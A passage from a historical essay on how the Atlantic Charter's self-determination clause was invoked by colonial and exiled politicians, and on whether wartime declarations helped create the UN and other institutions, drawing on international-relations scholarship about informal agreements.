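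Churchill's claim that Britain's declarations were complete was the weak part of his argument. In August 1940, Britain had promised India "free and equal partnership" in the Commonwealth, and Burma had a similar promise. Britain had declared much less about the African colonies, and the Colonial Office was soon uncomfortably aware that it had no clearly defined objectives. Ministers kept to Churchill's position anyway. In October 1941 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would carry out point three for "Native colonial peoples". George Hall, a Colonial Office minister, referred him to Churchill's statement, "to which I have nothing to add" (Hansard, 1941). Oliver Stanley, the new Colonial Secretary, repeated the position in November 1942 (Hansard, 1942). When asked three months later for a separate charter for the colonies, he had "at present no statement to make" (Hansard, 1943).

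Roosevelt took the opposite view in public. In a radio talk on 23 February 1942, he said the Charter applied "to the whole world", not only to the countries around the Atlantic. But he did not press Churchill to act on this reading, and Reeves points out that the American armed forces wanted to keep some of the Pacific islands they were taking from Japan.

### Burma and West Africa

U Saw, the premier of Burma under a British governor, was the first colonial politician to travel to London and invoke the Charter. He had proposed the trip on 29 July 1941, two weeks before the Charter came out, to seek a guarantee that Burma would become a self-governing Dominion after the war. The Charter gave him a better argument. In a pamphlet for journalists and members of Parliament, he pointed out that Britain had conquered the Burmese kingdom by force in the 1880s, so Burma could claim its independence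 back if point three applied without reservation. He presented self-government within the Commonwealth as a concession by Burma.

This was a fair reading of the text. The Charter referred to restoring "sovereign rights", words Churchill had added himself, and Burma had been a sovereign state within living memory.

When the two men met on 18 October, Churchill said that liberal ideas would prevail "on the lines of the Atlantic Charter" once Britain had won. He then called the Charter "an unilateral declaration" that his government was free to interpret, which is hard to reconcile with the rule he had announced to the Commons in September. U Saw left with a letter repeating Britain's willingness to discuss Burma's future after the war, an assurance that Amery privately described as "quite non-committal".

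U Saw went on to Washington, where British officials had already asked Roosevelt to echo Churchill's interpretation. Roosevelt rebuffed U Saw on much the same lines. On 26 November U Saw telegraphed to ask for a joint statement that the Charter applied "to all peoples, without exception", and the State Department recommended that Roosevelt not reply. In January 1942 the British arrested U Saw on his way home, after learning that he had visited the Japanese consul in Lisbon, and held him in Uganda for most of the next four years. He denied plotting with Japan. Reeves considers the mission's failure at least a contributing factor in U Saw's alleged change of sides, but does not think it was the cause.

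In November 1941 Nnamdi Azikiwe, a Nigerian newspaper editor who later became the country's first president, sent Churchill a telegram asking whether the Charter applied to British West Africa. Nobody answered, so he printed the telegram across the front page of his paper, the *West African Pilot*.

In August 1943 the British Council, which promoted British culture abroad, brought Azikiwe and seven other West African editors to Britain. He used the tour to present a memorandum, "The Atlantic Charter and British West Africa", which based its claims on point three. It called for internal self-government within ten years and complete self-government within fifteen, along with social, educational and economic reforms. It also set out citizens' rights and a plan for transferring power. The West African Students' Union had made a more radical proposal in April 1942, for immediate internal self-government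 and complete self-government within five years of the end of the war.

The Colonial Office did not reply to the memorandum. One internal note dismissed it as "clap-trap", and an official complained that few West Africans could be expected to understand it. Another official, Andrew Cohen, accepted that Azikiwe's recommendations probably represented what educated Africans wanted. By October, Stanley regarded Azikiwe as "the biggest danger of the lot".

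Azikiwe did not speak for all the editors or for all of West Africa. Coates (2025) reports in *The 1943 West African Editors’ Press Delegation to the United Kingdom* that he and his Nigeria Reconstruction Group had prepared the memorandum over the previous year, and that he briefed the other editors on the ship to Liverpool. Six of the eight signed it, one of them with 19 reservations. Abubakar Imam, who edited a Hausa newspaper and saw himself as representing northern Nigeria, refused because he thought it had too little support there. The Charter recognised the right of peoples to choose their government, but left unclear whether Nigeria contained one people or several.

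Stanley had already announced on 13 July 1943 that colonial policy aimed at eventual self-government, which surprised even his staff. This was a real change from telling questioners to reread Churchill's speech, but he did not give the dates the West Africans had asked for.

### South Africa and India

In "Africans' Claims in South Africa" (1943), the African National Congress, then the main organisation of black South Africans, went through the Charter clause by clause. Its December 1942 conference had asked its president, A. B. Xuma, to appoint a committee to study the text and draft a bill of rights for the peace conference. All the committee's members were African, so that they could reach their conclusions without outside influence. The 1943 conference unanimously adopted the document on 16 December.

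The committee called Africa the "acid test" of point three. It argued that some African territories could have sovereign rights and governments of their own choosing. South Africa was different because a white minority was politically entrenched there, so the ANC demanded full citizenship and direct participation in "all the councils of the state".

It also applied the Charter's other points. Under point one, on territorial gains, it called for independence for Italy's former African colonies and opposed handing the British protectorates of Bechuanaland, Basutoland and Swaziland to South Africa. It interpreted "improved labour standards" and "social security" in point five as a living wage, decent housing, training for skilled jobs and an end to the colour bar. It supported the destruction of Nazi tyranny in point six but called for an end to all racial domination everywhere, "including the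 Allied countries". It rejected the part of point eight under which some nations would disarm while others kept their weapons.

Xuma knew that he was stretching the text, and admitted in his preface that the Charter's expressions were vague and not obviously appropriate. He also noted press reports that Churchill had meant the Charter only for "the white people of the occupied countries in Europe". But South Africa had signed the 1942 Declaration, and so had endorsed the Charter's principles. Xuma asked to discuss the ANC's document with the prime minister, Jan Smuts, and was told that Smuts was "not prepared to discuss proposals which are wildly impracticable". Xuma had already written in the preface that the ANC's leaders were "not so foolish" as to think the government would grant their claims for the asking. He presented the document as a way of organising Africans for a long struggle.

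Indian nationalists needed the Charter less, because the Indian National Congress, the largest nationalist party, had been demanding complete independence for more than a decade. Britain was still offering partnership in the Commonwealth. Churchill offended people by naming India among the exceptions. Two days after his speech, the Labour member Reginald Sorensen told the Commons of "very great dismay" and said that people in Britain and India wanted to know why the principle should apply to other countries and not to their own. Amery replied that the same principles underlay the Charter and the growth of self-government in the Commonwealth (Hansard, 1941).

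In March 1942, with Japanese forces in Burma, Britain offered India Dominion status after the war. The Indian National Congress refused, largely because it wanted real power at once. That July, Mohandas Gandhi wrote to Roosevelt that Allied talk of fighting for freedom sounded hollow while Britain exploited India and Africa. In August, Congress called on the British to leave India, and the government imprisoned Congress leaders. India had already signed the 1942 Declaration, but Congress had played no part in the decision.

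### The Polish and Soviet reservations

Colonial politicians wanted governments to read the Charter broadly, but the Polish government-in-exile feared a broad reading. Witold Leitgeber, a Polish press officer in London, wrote in his diary, "The Atlantic Charter is disastrous for us." *Aliancki akces do Karty Atlantyckiej* (Hułas, 1996), a Polish article on how the allies came to adhere to the Charter, quotes the remark.

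Poland's main problem was with point two, on border changes. It hoped to take Danzig, East Prussia and part of Silesia from Germany, but most of the inhabitants were Germans who would hardly have agreed to the transfer. The Poles also disliked the promise of equal economic access for victors and vanquished, since the Charter did not mention compensation for what the Germans had destroyed. WW2DB's *Message from the Polish Embassy to the Department of State* (1941) reproduces a note warning that point two was "causing depression in Poland".

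Edward Raczyński, who became acting foreign minister that August, also had a more principled objection. He told Biddle, the American ambassador to the exiled governments, that Germany had carried out mass deportations in parts of Poland. A vote on borders would record only the wishes of those who were left, and might therefore reward the deportations. Biddle (1941), in *Message from Biddle to Hull*, accepted the point but also suspected a territorial motive. Poland officially insisted on its eastern frontier of 1921, but East Prussia would be useful compensation if the Soviet Union kept the land it had taken. When Polish officials raised the idea with the Dutch, the Dutch asked where the East Prussians would live. The Poles said they would live in Germany, which sounded to the Dutch more like an expulsion than an exchange of populations.

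On 25 August Raczyński sent Eden the text of a letter he wanted Britain to sign. It said that point two protected allied, friendly and neutral states, did not apply to enemy states, and did not rule out changes needed for European security. The Foreign Office considered a concession, but on 15 September Eden refused to give a private or public interpretation. A senior official, Orme Sargent, did not even want to receive a Polish letter on the subject, in case somebody quoted it "against us on some future occasion". Eden suggested that Poland state its own view at the meeting in St James's Palace and cite that statement at the peace conference. British officials then went over the Polish text, partly to make sure that its complaints about annexation and deportation would not seem to refer to the Soviet Union too.

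The Soviet government, by contrast, objected that nobody had consulted it. Molotov instructed Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, not to adhere to the Charter, complaining that Britain and the United States wanted to turn the Soviet Union into a free appendage of other powers. Maisky gave Eden "friendly advice" against issuing important declarations in the middle of the Atlantic. Britain badly wanted Soviet agreement, and on 16 September Eden accepted Maisky's terms, under which the ambassador would open the meeting with a general statement of Soviet policy before anyone mentioned the Charter.

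On 24 September, Maisky said that the Soviet Union had always followed the principle of self-determination, including towards the nationalities within its own frontiers. He said it agreed with the Charter's fundamental principles, but considered that their practical application would have to adapt to "the circumstances, needs and historic peculiarities of particular countries". Eden then introduced a resolution in which the governments made known "their adherence to the common principles". Representatives of the other governments said that they adhered, but Maisky referred them to his earlier speech. Hułas observes that Maisky made it sound as if the Western powers were joining the Soviet Union's principles.

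Eden also referred the meeting to Churchill's explanation of 9 September. Britain, Poland and the Soviet Union had therefore each said how they would interpret the text before the governments adopted a single resolution. The Spectator's *The Allies and the Charter* (1941) nevertheless described their acceptance as unreserved, and concluded that Russia must now be considered to have given up its claim to Polish territory. More shrewdly, it thought the Poles must be a little worried about self-determination for some people in the lands they had lost, many of whom were Ukrainian or Belarusian.

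### What happened to point three in eastern Europe

The Baltic states had no seat at the St James's Palace meeting and never signed the 1942 Declaration. Moscow held that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined the Soviet Union voluntarily in 1940, though the elections beforehand were held under Soviet occupation. The United States refused to recognise the annexation. In December 1941 Stalin asked Britain to accept the Soviet frontiers of June 1941, which included the three countries and eastern Poland. In March 1942 Churchill told Roosevelt that the Charter should not be read as denying Russia those frontiers. Sikorski, the Polish prime minister, was in Washington that month with a memorandum about the Anglo-Soviet talks, according to a State Department record. The Anglo-Soviet treaty of May 1942 left out the question of frontiers.

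At Tehran in 1943, Roosevelt told Stalin, half joking, that he would not go to war over the Baltic states when the Red Army retook them, but that the American public would want some expression of the will of the people there. The Red Army returned in 1944, and the three countries did not recover their independence until 1991.

At Yalta the three leaders agreed that the Soviet Union would keep most of the Polish territory it had taken in the east and that Poland would receive land from Germany. After the war Poland took over Danzig, the southern part of East Prussia and German territory as far as the rivers Oder and Neisse. The German inhabitants fled or were expelled, and nobody consulted the population on either side. Point two thus failed to prevent the gains that the Polish government had feared it would rule out, although a different Polish government received them. In February 1944 Churchill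 had told the Commons that the Charter would not bar territorial changes in enemy countries, which was the main part of what Raczyński had asked Eden to put in writing in 1941.

The Yalta Declaration on Liberated Europe took up point three. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin promised to help liberated countries set up broadly representative governments and hold free elections. They also reaffirmed the Charter, but its promise to restore self-government now covered only peoples who had lost it by force to "the aggressor nations". This excluded the Baltic peoples and every British colony. According to the American minutes, Churchill also said at the conference that the reference to the Charter did not apply to the British Empire.

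Even for the countries it covered, the Yalta declaration was hard to use. The three governments had to consult only when all three thought it necessary, so any of them could block a joint response. Within weeks, a Soviet deputy foreign minister pressed the king of Romania into appointing a government dominated by communists and their allies. The United States invoked the declaration, but Molotov declined to consult.

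### "Nobody ever signed the Atlantic Charter"

On 19 December 1944, seven weeks before Yalta, a reporter asked Roosevelt whether Churchill had ever signed the Charter. "Nobody ever signed the Atlantic Charter", he answered (Roosevelt, *Excerpts from the Press Conference*, 1944). As far as he knew, there was no copy, only scraps of paper with corrections in several people's handwriting, which aides had sent to the two governments and the press. The closest thing to an original was what the ships' radio operators had.

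The reporters had good reason to be puzzled. The White House had released the text in 1941 with Roosevelt's and Churchill's names at the bottom, and Churchill had told the Commons that the two of them had signed it on 12 August. When the reporters pressed him, Roosevelt said it had been "signed in substance". Asked if he wished he had a formal document, he said no, except for sightseers in Washington.

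This changed very little legally, because the Charter was nonbinding with or without signatures. One reporter also pointed out that the United Nations had signed up to it through the 1942 Declaration. "Oh, yes," said Roosevelt, "that's all signed." But his earlier remark sounded like a retreat because it came while Poland's future was in dispute and British troops were fighting left-wing forces in Athens.

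Another reporter raised the matter on 22 December, saying that critics thought the Charter was slipping away. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atlantic Charter*, Roosevelt replied that its objectives were as valid as they had been in 1941, and compared them to the Ten Commandments, which people also failed to live up to. This let him keep endorsing point three without saying when anyone should expect to benefit from it. Reeves sees this as the end of Roosevelt's long retreat from his "whole world" speech.

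### Did the principle bind its authors?

Elizabeth Borgwardt, a historian of American diplomacy and law, thinks the Charter had effects its authors never intended. She titled a 2006 article on the Charter "When you state a moral principle, you are stuck with it". In her account, the Charter's lofty language drew attention to the rights the democracies were denying to people under their own rule. She emphasizes the example of Nelson Mandela, who recalled the Charter in his memoir as a statement of individual rights for people of every race.

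The behaviour of British officials gives her argument a good deal of support. From the first day, Amery expected the Charter to cause Britain trouble, and Sargent worried about having its interpretation quoted against him. Ministers faced the same question in Parliament for years, and the answers quoted above never flatly denied that colonial peoples had a right to choose their government. By calling colonial policy "in harmony" with the Charter, ministers also invited people to check whether it was. The questions probably helped to bring about Stanley's 1943 promise of eventual self-government, though Japan's conquest of Malaya and Singapore and pressure from Washington would also have pushed Britain towards it.

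Britain could not disown the principle, but it was not obliged to act on it. U Saw, Azikiwe, the ANC and the Indian National Congress all failed to get what they asked for during the war. Reeves attributes what decolonisation there was to anticolonial movements and changes in the international system, not to any wish in London or Washington to honour the Charter.

Borgwardt's argument also depends on someone being able to hold leaders to their words. Churchill had to face Sorensen and Roosevelt had to face reporters, but Stalin faced neither a free press nor a real parliament. Hułas notes that the Soviet government generally did not cite the Charter, even after the other allies had begun quoting it to defend their interests. The Baltic peoples had at least as strong a claim under point three as the Burmese, but nobody in Moscow could press it.

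Samuel Moyn objects in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that anticolonial movements wanted self-determination for peoples, and that human rights, meaning protection for individuals against any state, became a major international cause only in the 1970s. Azikiwe's memorandum fits this view well, since its list of citizens' rights was part of a plan for self-government. The ANC's document is harder to reconcile with Moyn's argument. The ANC did not want a separate state, and used the Charter's clause on self-determination to demand equal rights from the South African government.

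A. W. B. Simpson, in *Human Rights and the End of Empire* (2001), is also sceptical about what the Charter did for human rights. The Charter's text supports his view, because it does not contain the phrase "human rights".

Mark Mazower calls the Charter "a deeply ambiguous document" in *No Enchanted Palace* (2009), and argues that some of the UN's founders expected it to preserve empire. Smuts is his central example, and the ANC's experience supports his argument. Smuts, who as prime minister would not discuss the ANC's claims, helped to write the preamble to the UN Charter, which affirms faith in fundamental human rights. The UN Charter also made self-determination a principle but set no date for colonies to achieve it.

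Reeves partly disagrees that the Charter was ambiguous. He thinks the intentions behind it were unclear but that its words, taken at face value, plainly declared a universal right. He is right about "all", and Churchill had to give a speech to get around it. "Peoples" was less clear, as Beattie, Raczyński and Imam each discovered. Even a reader acting in good faith could not have told from the word whose wishes should count in Ulster, East Prussia or northern Nigeria.

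The dates support Reeves's larger point that the Charter gave existing movements a useful argument but did not create them. U Saw was planning his trip before the Charter appeared, and Azikiwe had been campaigning for years. Both men asked Britain for self-government inside the Commonwealth, and Britain later had reason to regret refusing. Nigeria stayed in the Commonwealth when it became independent in 1960. Burma's postwar leaders would not accept what U Saw had asked for in 1941, and they took the country out of the Commonwealth at independence in 1948.

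## Did the declarations help to bring the institutions about?

Delegates signed the UN Charter less than four years after Roosevelt and Churchill published the Atlantic Charter, but this does not prove that the earlier text helped to produce the later one. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, a study of environmental treaties, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) point out that governments tend to announce a goal when it already has considerable support. That support could produce both the announcement and the later policy, even if the announcement had no effect.

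Sumner Welles's career is a reason for caution about crediting the Atlantic Charter with the institutions that followed. He helped to draft the Charter and then led the State Department's postwar planning, so similar wording in the two projects may only reflect his work on both. He also wanted a world organisation before the Charter came out, and gave a speech called "An Association of Nations" three weeks earlier, on 22 July 1941. O'Sullivan calls him the administration's strongest advocate of an American-led order built around a new organisation.

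There are four main ways in which a declaration might help to bring an institution about:

- It gives planners wording that governments have already accepted.
- It defines a group that somebody can later call together.
- It makes retreat costly, because the public has heard the promise.
- It postpones disputes that would have blocked any agreement.

### Agreed wording and a defined group

If the declarations' agreed wording helped to bring the institutions about, later drafters should have reused it and avoided arguments by doing so. Reuse alone would not show that the wording helped, because drafters may have copied it out of habit. State Department officials put the Atlantic Charter's phrase about a "system of general security" into their draft protocol of August 1943, but the shorter version that followed within days omitted it with little loss. In 1944 and 1945 governments argued mostly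 about seats, vetoes and trusteeship, and the Atlantic Charter had no wording on any of these.

The Moscow Declaration of 1943 is a better example. US senators were already debating how strongly to endorse a postwar organisation when the four powers published the declaration. The Senate then adopted its wording almost unchanged, so it did not have to agree on wording of its own.

The evidence for the second way, defining a group, is stronger. The three leaders at Yalta used the list of signatories to the 1942 Declaration to decide whom to invite. It is harder to show that the list changed the result, because without it they could have invited every country at war with the Axis and ended up with nearly the same countries. The list made the most difference in awkward cases. India was under British rule and Poland had two rival governments, but both countries had already signed, so nobody had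 to decide from scratch whether they belonged.

The Declaration also gave planners a group of signatories to work with during the war, and Pasvolsky built his plan for a provisional council around that group. But a list of signatories could not keep the group together by itself, since the Declaration did not provide for regular meetings.

### Public promises and postponed disputes

Showing that publicity made promises harder to abandon would require an example of a leader who wanted to break one but kept it for fear of the public reaction. The Charter offers no such example for the UN, because Roosevelt had struck out the promise of an international organisation and could have dropped the idea in 1942 without breaking his word. The Charter did make a public promise on self-government. British ministers avoided openly denying it, but they did not give colonial politicians what they asked for.

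American officials also had a history of treating informal agreements as easy to abandon. Bradley and colleagues recount that Robert Lansing, then Secretary of State, exchanged notes with Japan about China in 1917. Two years later he told senators that the agreement was not binding and would be American policy only as long as the president and the State Department wanted it to be.

Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) give a reason to expect that the public would put little pressure on leaders to honor nonbinding texts. They link the political damage leaders suffer at home for breaking an agreement to how legally binding it is, and argue that democracies suffer this damage most and may avoid binding treaties because of it. They studied environmental agreements, so the argument may not fully apply to a wartime alliance. But Myron Taylor had a similar worry in 1943, when he urged Roosevelt to seek a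 pact instead of a declaration.

Postponing disputes certainly helped Roosevelt and Churchill to publish the Atlantic Charter. Whether it also helped to create institutions depends on whether the disputes became easier to settle later. The dispute over an international organisation did become easier to settle. Roosevelt had opposed mentioning one in August 1941, but by late 1943 his government was proposing it. The disputes over trade and Poland's borders did not ease in the same way. The balance of power changed, and whoever had gained strength got more of what they wanted. Britain needed American supplies by the time it accepted Article VII of the Lend-Lease agreement, and the Red Army was in Poland by the time of Yalta.

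A government that expects its position to weaken therefore has good reason to distrust vague wording and to seek a written interpretation early, as the Polish government-in-exile did.

### The case that the UN would have come anyway

The rival explanation is that the UN would have been created without either declaration. The United States came out of the war with roughly half of the world's manufacturing output, and most of its allies needed its money or supplies. The main powers that had defied the League were now either defeated or, in the Soviet case, part of the winning coalition. Planners could also use the League as a working model and learn from its mistakes. When Pasvolsky set out options in 1943 for choosing a council, he started with the League Council and its four kinds of seat. By the San Francisco conference, American officials had been working on the problem for more than three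 years.

Pasvolsky's memorandum contains some of the best evidence for this view. He listed eight activities in which the United States would have to take part during the war or immediately after it, including setting surrender terms, occupying enemy countries, punishing war criminals, providing relief and looking after displaced people. Each needed "some form of international arrangement". He then listed seven longer-term tasks, from settling disputes to regulating armaments. He derived the need for an organisation from the work to be done, and this work would have existed even if Roosevelt and Churchill had never met off Newfoundland.

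Even a Soviet refusal would not have ended the project. Pasvolsky wrote that if Moscow proved reluctant, the need for a close-knit agency among the other allies would become "even more emphatic".

O'Sullivan's account of Welles also supports the rival explanation. He thinks Welles used international means to pursue largely national ideas of security and prosperity, and calculated that moral arguments would sustain the war effort better than appeals to self-interest. On this reading, the declarations helped to win support for a policy that American officials would have wanted anyway.

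The rival explanation is weakest on what happened after the First World War. The United States had won that war too, its economy was already the world's largest, and President Wilson had experts planning the peace. In January 1918, in the last of his Fourteen Points, Wilson had publicly called for "a general association of nations", a much more explicit commitment than anything in the Atlantic Charter. The League of Nations opened two years later, but in March 1920 the Senate fell seven votes short of the majority needed to join it. In July 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. Power and victory can produce an organisation, but neither they nor Wilson's declaration guaranteed American membership.

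Much of the Senate's shift from rejecting the League in 1920 to approving the UN Charter in 1945 probably came from Pearl Harbor, the memory of the League, and Roosevelt's decision to involve senators of both parties early. The declarations may have helped by letting him commit the country in small steps, first to principles in 1941, then to a wartime alliance, and then to a four-power statement that the Senate could endorse. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from that of the war itself.

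The declarations were more likely to have affected what kind of UN emerged. In August 1943 Pasvolsky still thought that Moscow might choose "very limited participation in world affairs". He saw his provisional agency partly as a way to find out, and noted that other countries would also see it as a test of American intentions. The Moscow Declaration provided a less demanding test two months later, and the Soviet Union passed it by signing. An organisation without the Soviet Union would probably have looked more like a permanent Western alliance.

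### Two promises that came to little

Governments also promised to reduce armaments and open up trade. These promises help test both explanations because they had much the same background as the promise of a peace organisation.

Four years of declarations supporting arms reduction could not make up for the lack of trust between Washington and Moscow. The Atlantic Charter, the Moscow Declaration and Article 26 of the UN Charter all endorsed the goal, and Pasvolsky's 1943 papers included a plan for a Security and Armaments Commission that would recommend limits and carry out inspections. But the Security Council has never produced the plans that Article 26 calls for. The General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, and the Security Council created one on conventional arms a year later. Both deadlocked as the Cold War set in, and in 1952 the Assembly replaced them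 with a single body that also made little progress.

Trade fits the rival explanation less well. The United States wanted an international trade organisation, had the power to press for one and spent years planning it. In March 1948, 53 countries signed a charter for the organisation in Havana. Congress never approved the charter, and in December 1950 the Truman administration stopped asking it to. If American power, victory and staff work had been enough to produce an institution, they should have produced the trade organisation too.

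The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 governments had signed in October 1947 as a provisional arrangement to cut tariffs, did survive. It remained provisional until the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, more than 53 years after the Atlantic Charter. So the trade clause was not a complete failure, particularly if judged by lower tariffs rather than by the creation of a permanent organization.

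The trade plan had the stronger legal foundation, since Article VII was a binding agreement, while the idea of a peace organisation rested on declarations until 1945. But timing seems to have mattered more. Delegates finished the UN Charter while the war with Japan continued, and the Senate voted on it within five weeks. The trade charter reached Congress after the wartime alliance had broken up. This supports Welles's and Taylor's view that governments should settle the shape of the peace before the fighting stopped. It also suggests the declarations helped, since they let governments start work without waiting for a treaty.

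### Why governments choose informal agreements

Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments use treaties to make their promises more believable, by staking the country's reputation on keeping them. Informal agreements have a more ambiguous status, and Lipson argues that governments choose them for this reason. They can avoid a formal, visible pledge and the difficulties of ratification, reach a deal quickly and quietly, and change or abandon it later. He does not think that informal agreements deal with less important matters, since one of them resolved the Cuban missile crisis.

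Most of these reasons fit the Atlantic Charter. Roosevelt wanted a text within days, did not want a Senate vote, and kept his freedom to change course. But he and Churchill gave the greatest possible publicity to a text that committed them to very little, whereas President Kennedy, in the missile crisis, made a fairly definite promise to remove American missiles from Turkey and kept it secret. Lipson's theory explains why Roosevelt and Churchill avoided a treaty, but does not fully explain why they wanted publicity.

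Lipson also helps explain why Article VII achieved less than its legal status suggests. A domestic court can fill the gaps in an incomplete contract, but an incomplete international agreement usually stays incomplete. He cites the lawyer Richard Baxter, who thought no one could force states to reach agreement just because they had promised to negotiate, and that complaints about bad faith in such talks were "mere rhetoric".

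Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, distinguish "hard" from "soft" law by how binding an obligation is, how precise it is, and how far governments delegate interpreting or enforcing it to an outside body, such as a court. Hard law is binding and precise, and an appropriate outside body interprets or enforces it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects, and Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often prefer it.

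Their three parts make it easier to see what changed between 1941 and 1945. The Atlantic Charter was weak on all three. The promise in the 1942 Declaration not to make a separate peace was more precise and probably binding, but no outside body could rule on it. The UN Charter was clearly binding and gave real authority to the Security Council. It was not always more precise, but governments had partly dealt with vague terms by agreeing on a procedure for deciding what they meant. For example, the Charter does not define a "threat to the peace" and leaves the Council to determine whether one exists.

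Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argues for treating agreements as either legally binding or not, though their other features vary by degree. He separates legal form from substance, which is how much an agreement requires governments to change, and from structure, which is how their compliance is checked. A nonbinding text can demand far more of governments than a treaty does.

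This distinction explains why Churchill worried about point three of the Atlantic Charter even though no court could enforce it. Taken literally, the right of all peoples to choose their government required little of the United States but enormous changes from the British Empire. Raustiala observes that states facing especially deep commitments are less likely to take part in an agreement. Churchill and Maisky, the Soviet ambassador, found it easier to take part and announce narrower readings, which nobody could overrule because the Charter had no structure for checking compliance.

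Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and nonbinding texts can also work against each other. For example, Churchill used the Ottawa agreements, which were already in force, to weaken the Charter's trade clause, and Hull then tried to use the clause to undermine the agreements.

### How often informal arrangements harden

In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) counted 149 informal intergovernmental organisations created since 1815. These are groups of at least three states, such as the Group of Seven (G7), that meet repeatedly at a high level but began without a treaty or a permanent secretariat.

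| What had happened by 2017 | Number of bodies |
|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 |
| Gained a secretariat only | 21 |
| Gained a treaty only | 4 |
| Gained both | 11 |
| Ended without a replacement | 19 |

About a quarter of these bodies became more formal, but only 11 became fully formal. Those 11 took more than 20 years on average. The average is a poor guide to the typical case because it appears to include the 122 years that the American republics took to turn their inter-American system into the Organization of American States. Spread over 11 cases, those 122 years account for about 11 years of the average. Many of the 94 informal bodies are young, though, and may still change.

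Governments often prefer to stay informal. *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, which uses a separate dataset, finds that one third of the international organisations now operating were founded through nonbinding instruments. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32 percent of informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 percent of formal ones, and suggest that governments are especially protective of their sovereignty and secrets in this area. The UN, a formal organisation with authority over war and peace, is therefore an unusual outcome.

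These figures don't show how likely a declaration is to lead to an institution. Vabulas and Snidal counted bodies that met repeatedly and excluded one-off conferences. The Atlantic Charter would not qualify, since only two governments issued it and it set up no meetings. The count also omits declarations that nobody followed up, so declarations probably lead to institutions less often than these bodies do.

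Benveniste and colleagues ask instead whether ambitious goals change what governments do. They examined nearly 700 environmental agreements, grouped them into 73 areas, and looked for specific, ambitious goals that carried no legal obligation, such as limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Such goals could have had a significant effect of their own in only two areas, acid rain in Europe and damage to the ozone layer. Even there, the goals mainly encouraged governments that were already willing to act.

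Only eight of the 73 areas had goals of this kind, so two out of eight is a fairer measure than two out of 73. The researchers also set a high bar by requiring costly changes that governments would not otherwise have made. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes an inspiring text will win over reluctant governments. The Atlantic Charter was much vaguer than a temperature target, and the Soviet Union and Britain both changed their policies less than its wording suggested.

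### Other declarations and how long they took

| Declaration | Later treaty or organisation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Charter, August 1941 | UN Charter, June 1945 | Nearly 4 years |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, December 1948 | Two human rights covenants, December 1966 | 18 years |
| Declaration on racial discrimination, November 1963 | Convention, December 1965 | 2 years |
| Declaration on outer space, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | 3 years |
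| US–Soviet Basic Principles, May 1972 | None | |
| Helsinki Final Act, August 1975 | Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, January 1995 | 19 years |
| Declaration on torture, December 1975 | Convention, December 1984 | 9 years |
| Declaration on religious intolerance, November 1981 | None | 45 years so far |
| Forest Principles, June 1992 | None | 34 years so far |

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a statement of aspirations. The UN meant to follow it soon with a treaty, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *International Human Rights and the International Human Rights System*, but Cold War disagreements delayed this. Governments split the rights between two treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. In 1953 the United States announced that it would join neither. The Assembly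 adopted both treaties in 1966, and they took effect in 1976.

The length of the gap between declaration and treaty depends on which treaty one counts. Western European governments signed their own human rights convention in November 1950, less than two years after the Universal Declaration, and cited the Declaration in its preamble. They agreed about most of the content and were willing to set up a court. A binding treaty among all members of the UN came 18 years after the Declaration.

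The outer space declaration led quickly to a treaty for a similar reason. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could do much in space in 1963, and each wanted to stop the other from claiming the Moon. The 1967 treaty repeated most of the declaration's principles and added a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Assembly had called for in another nonbinding resolution in October 1963. Bradley and colleagues cite the view that spacefaring states have since preferred to supplement the existing treaties with nonbinding principles and technical guidelines rather than make more binding law.

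The Helsinki Final Act was a political agreement among 35 states in Europe and North America. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders, and Western governments obtained promises on human rights in return. The text also provided for a follow-up meeting, which led to others. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague formed groups to monitor the promises, and Western diplomats raised the groups' findings at these meetings. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that this process helped end communism in Europe.

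Governments gave the Helsinki process a small secretariat in 1990 and renamed it the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) from January 1995. Vabulas and Snidal count the OSCE among the 11 bodies that acquired both a treaty and a secretariat. That classification is doubtful because the OSCE has never had a founding treaty, and Raustiala noted in 2005 that it still relied on nonbinding commitments. Helsinki is therefore poor evidence that declarations eventually become law, though it is good evidence that regular meetings and determined citizens can give a declaration some force.

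The clearest link between a declaration and a treaty is in the torture case. The General Assembly condemned torture in a declaration in 1975, and two years later it asked the Commission on Human Rights to draft a convention "in the light of the principles embodied in the Declaration". The Assembly recalled this request when it adopted the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). The declaration was the drafters' starting point, though governments might have banned torture without it.

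### Declarations that led nowhere

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles in Moscow in 1972, hoping to set rules for relations between their countries. Lipson describes the text as vague and ambiguous. Worse, it wrongly suggested that the United States had accepted the Soviet view of how the two powers could compete in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called parts of it a "pseudoagreement". Vague wording is more dangerous when each side believes that the other has conceded. The Atlantic Charter's trade clause also hid a disagreement, but officials knew about it and kept negotiating.

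The forest principles were less ambitious. Governments at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment could not agree on a forest treaty, so they adopted a set of principles whose official title begins with the words "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement". No global forest treaty has followed. The principles gave governments an agreement to present after Rio, and may also have made the lack of a treaty easier to accept.

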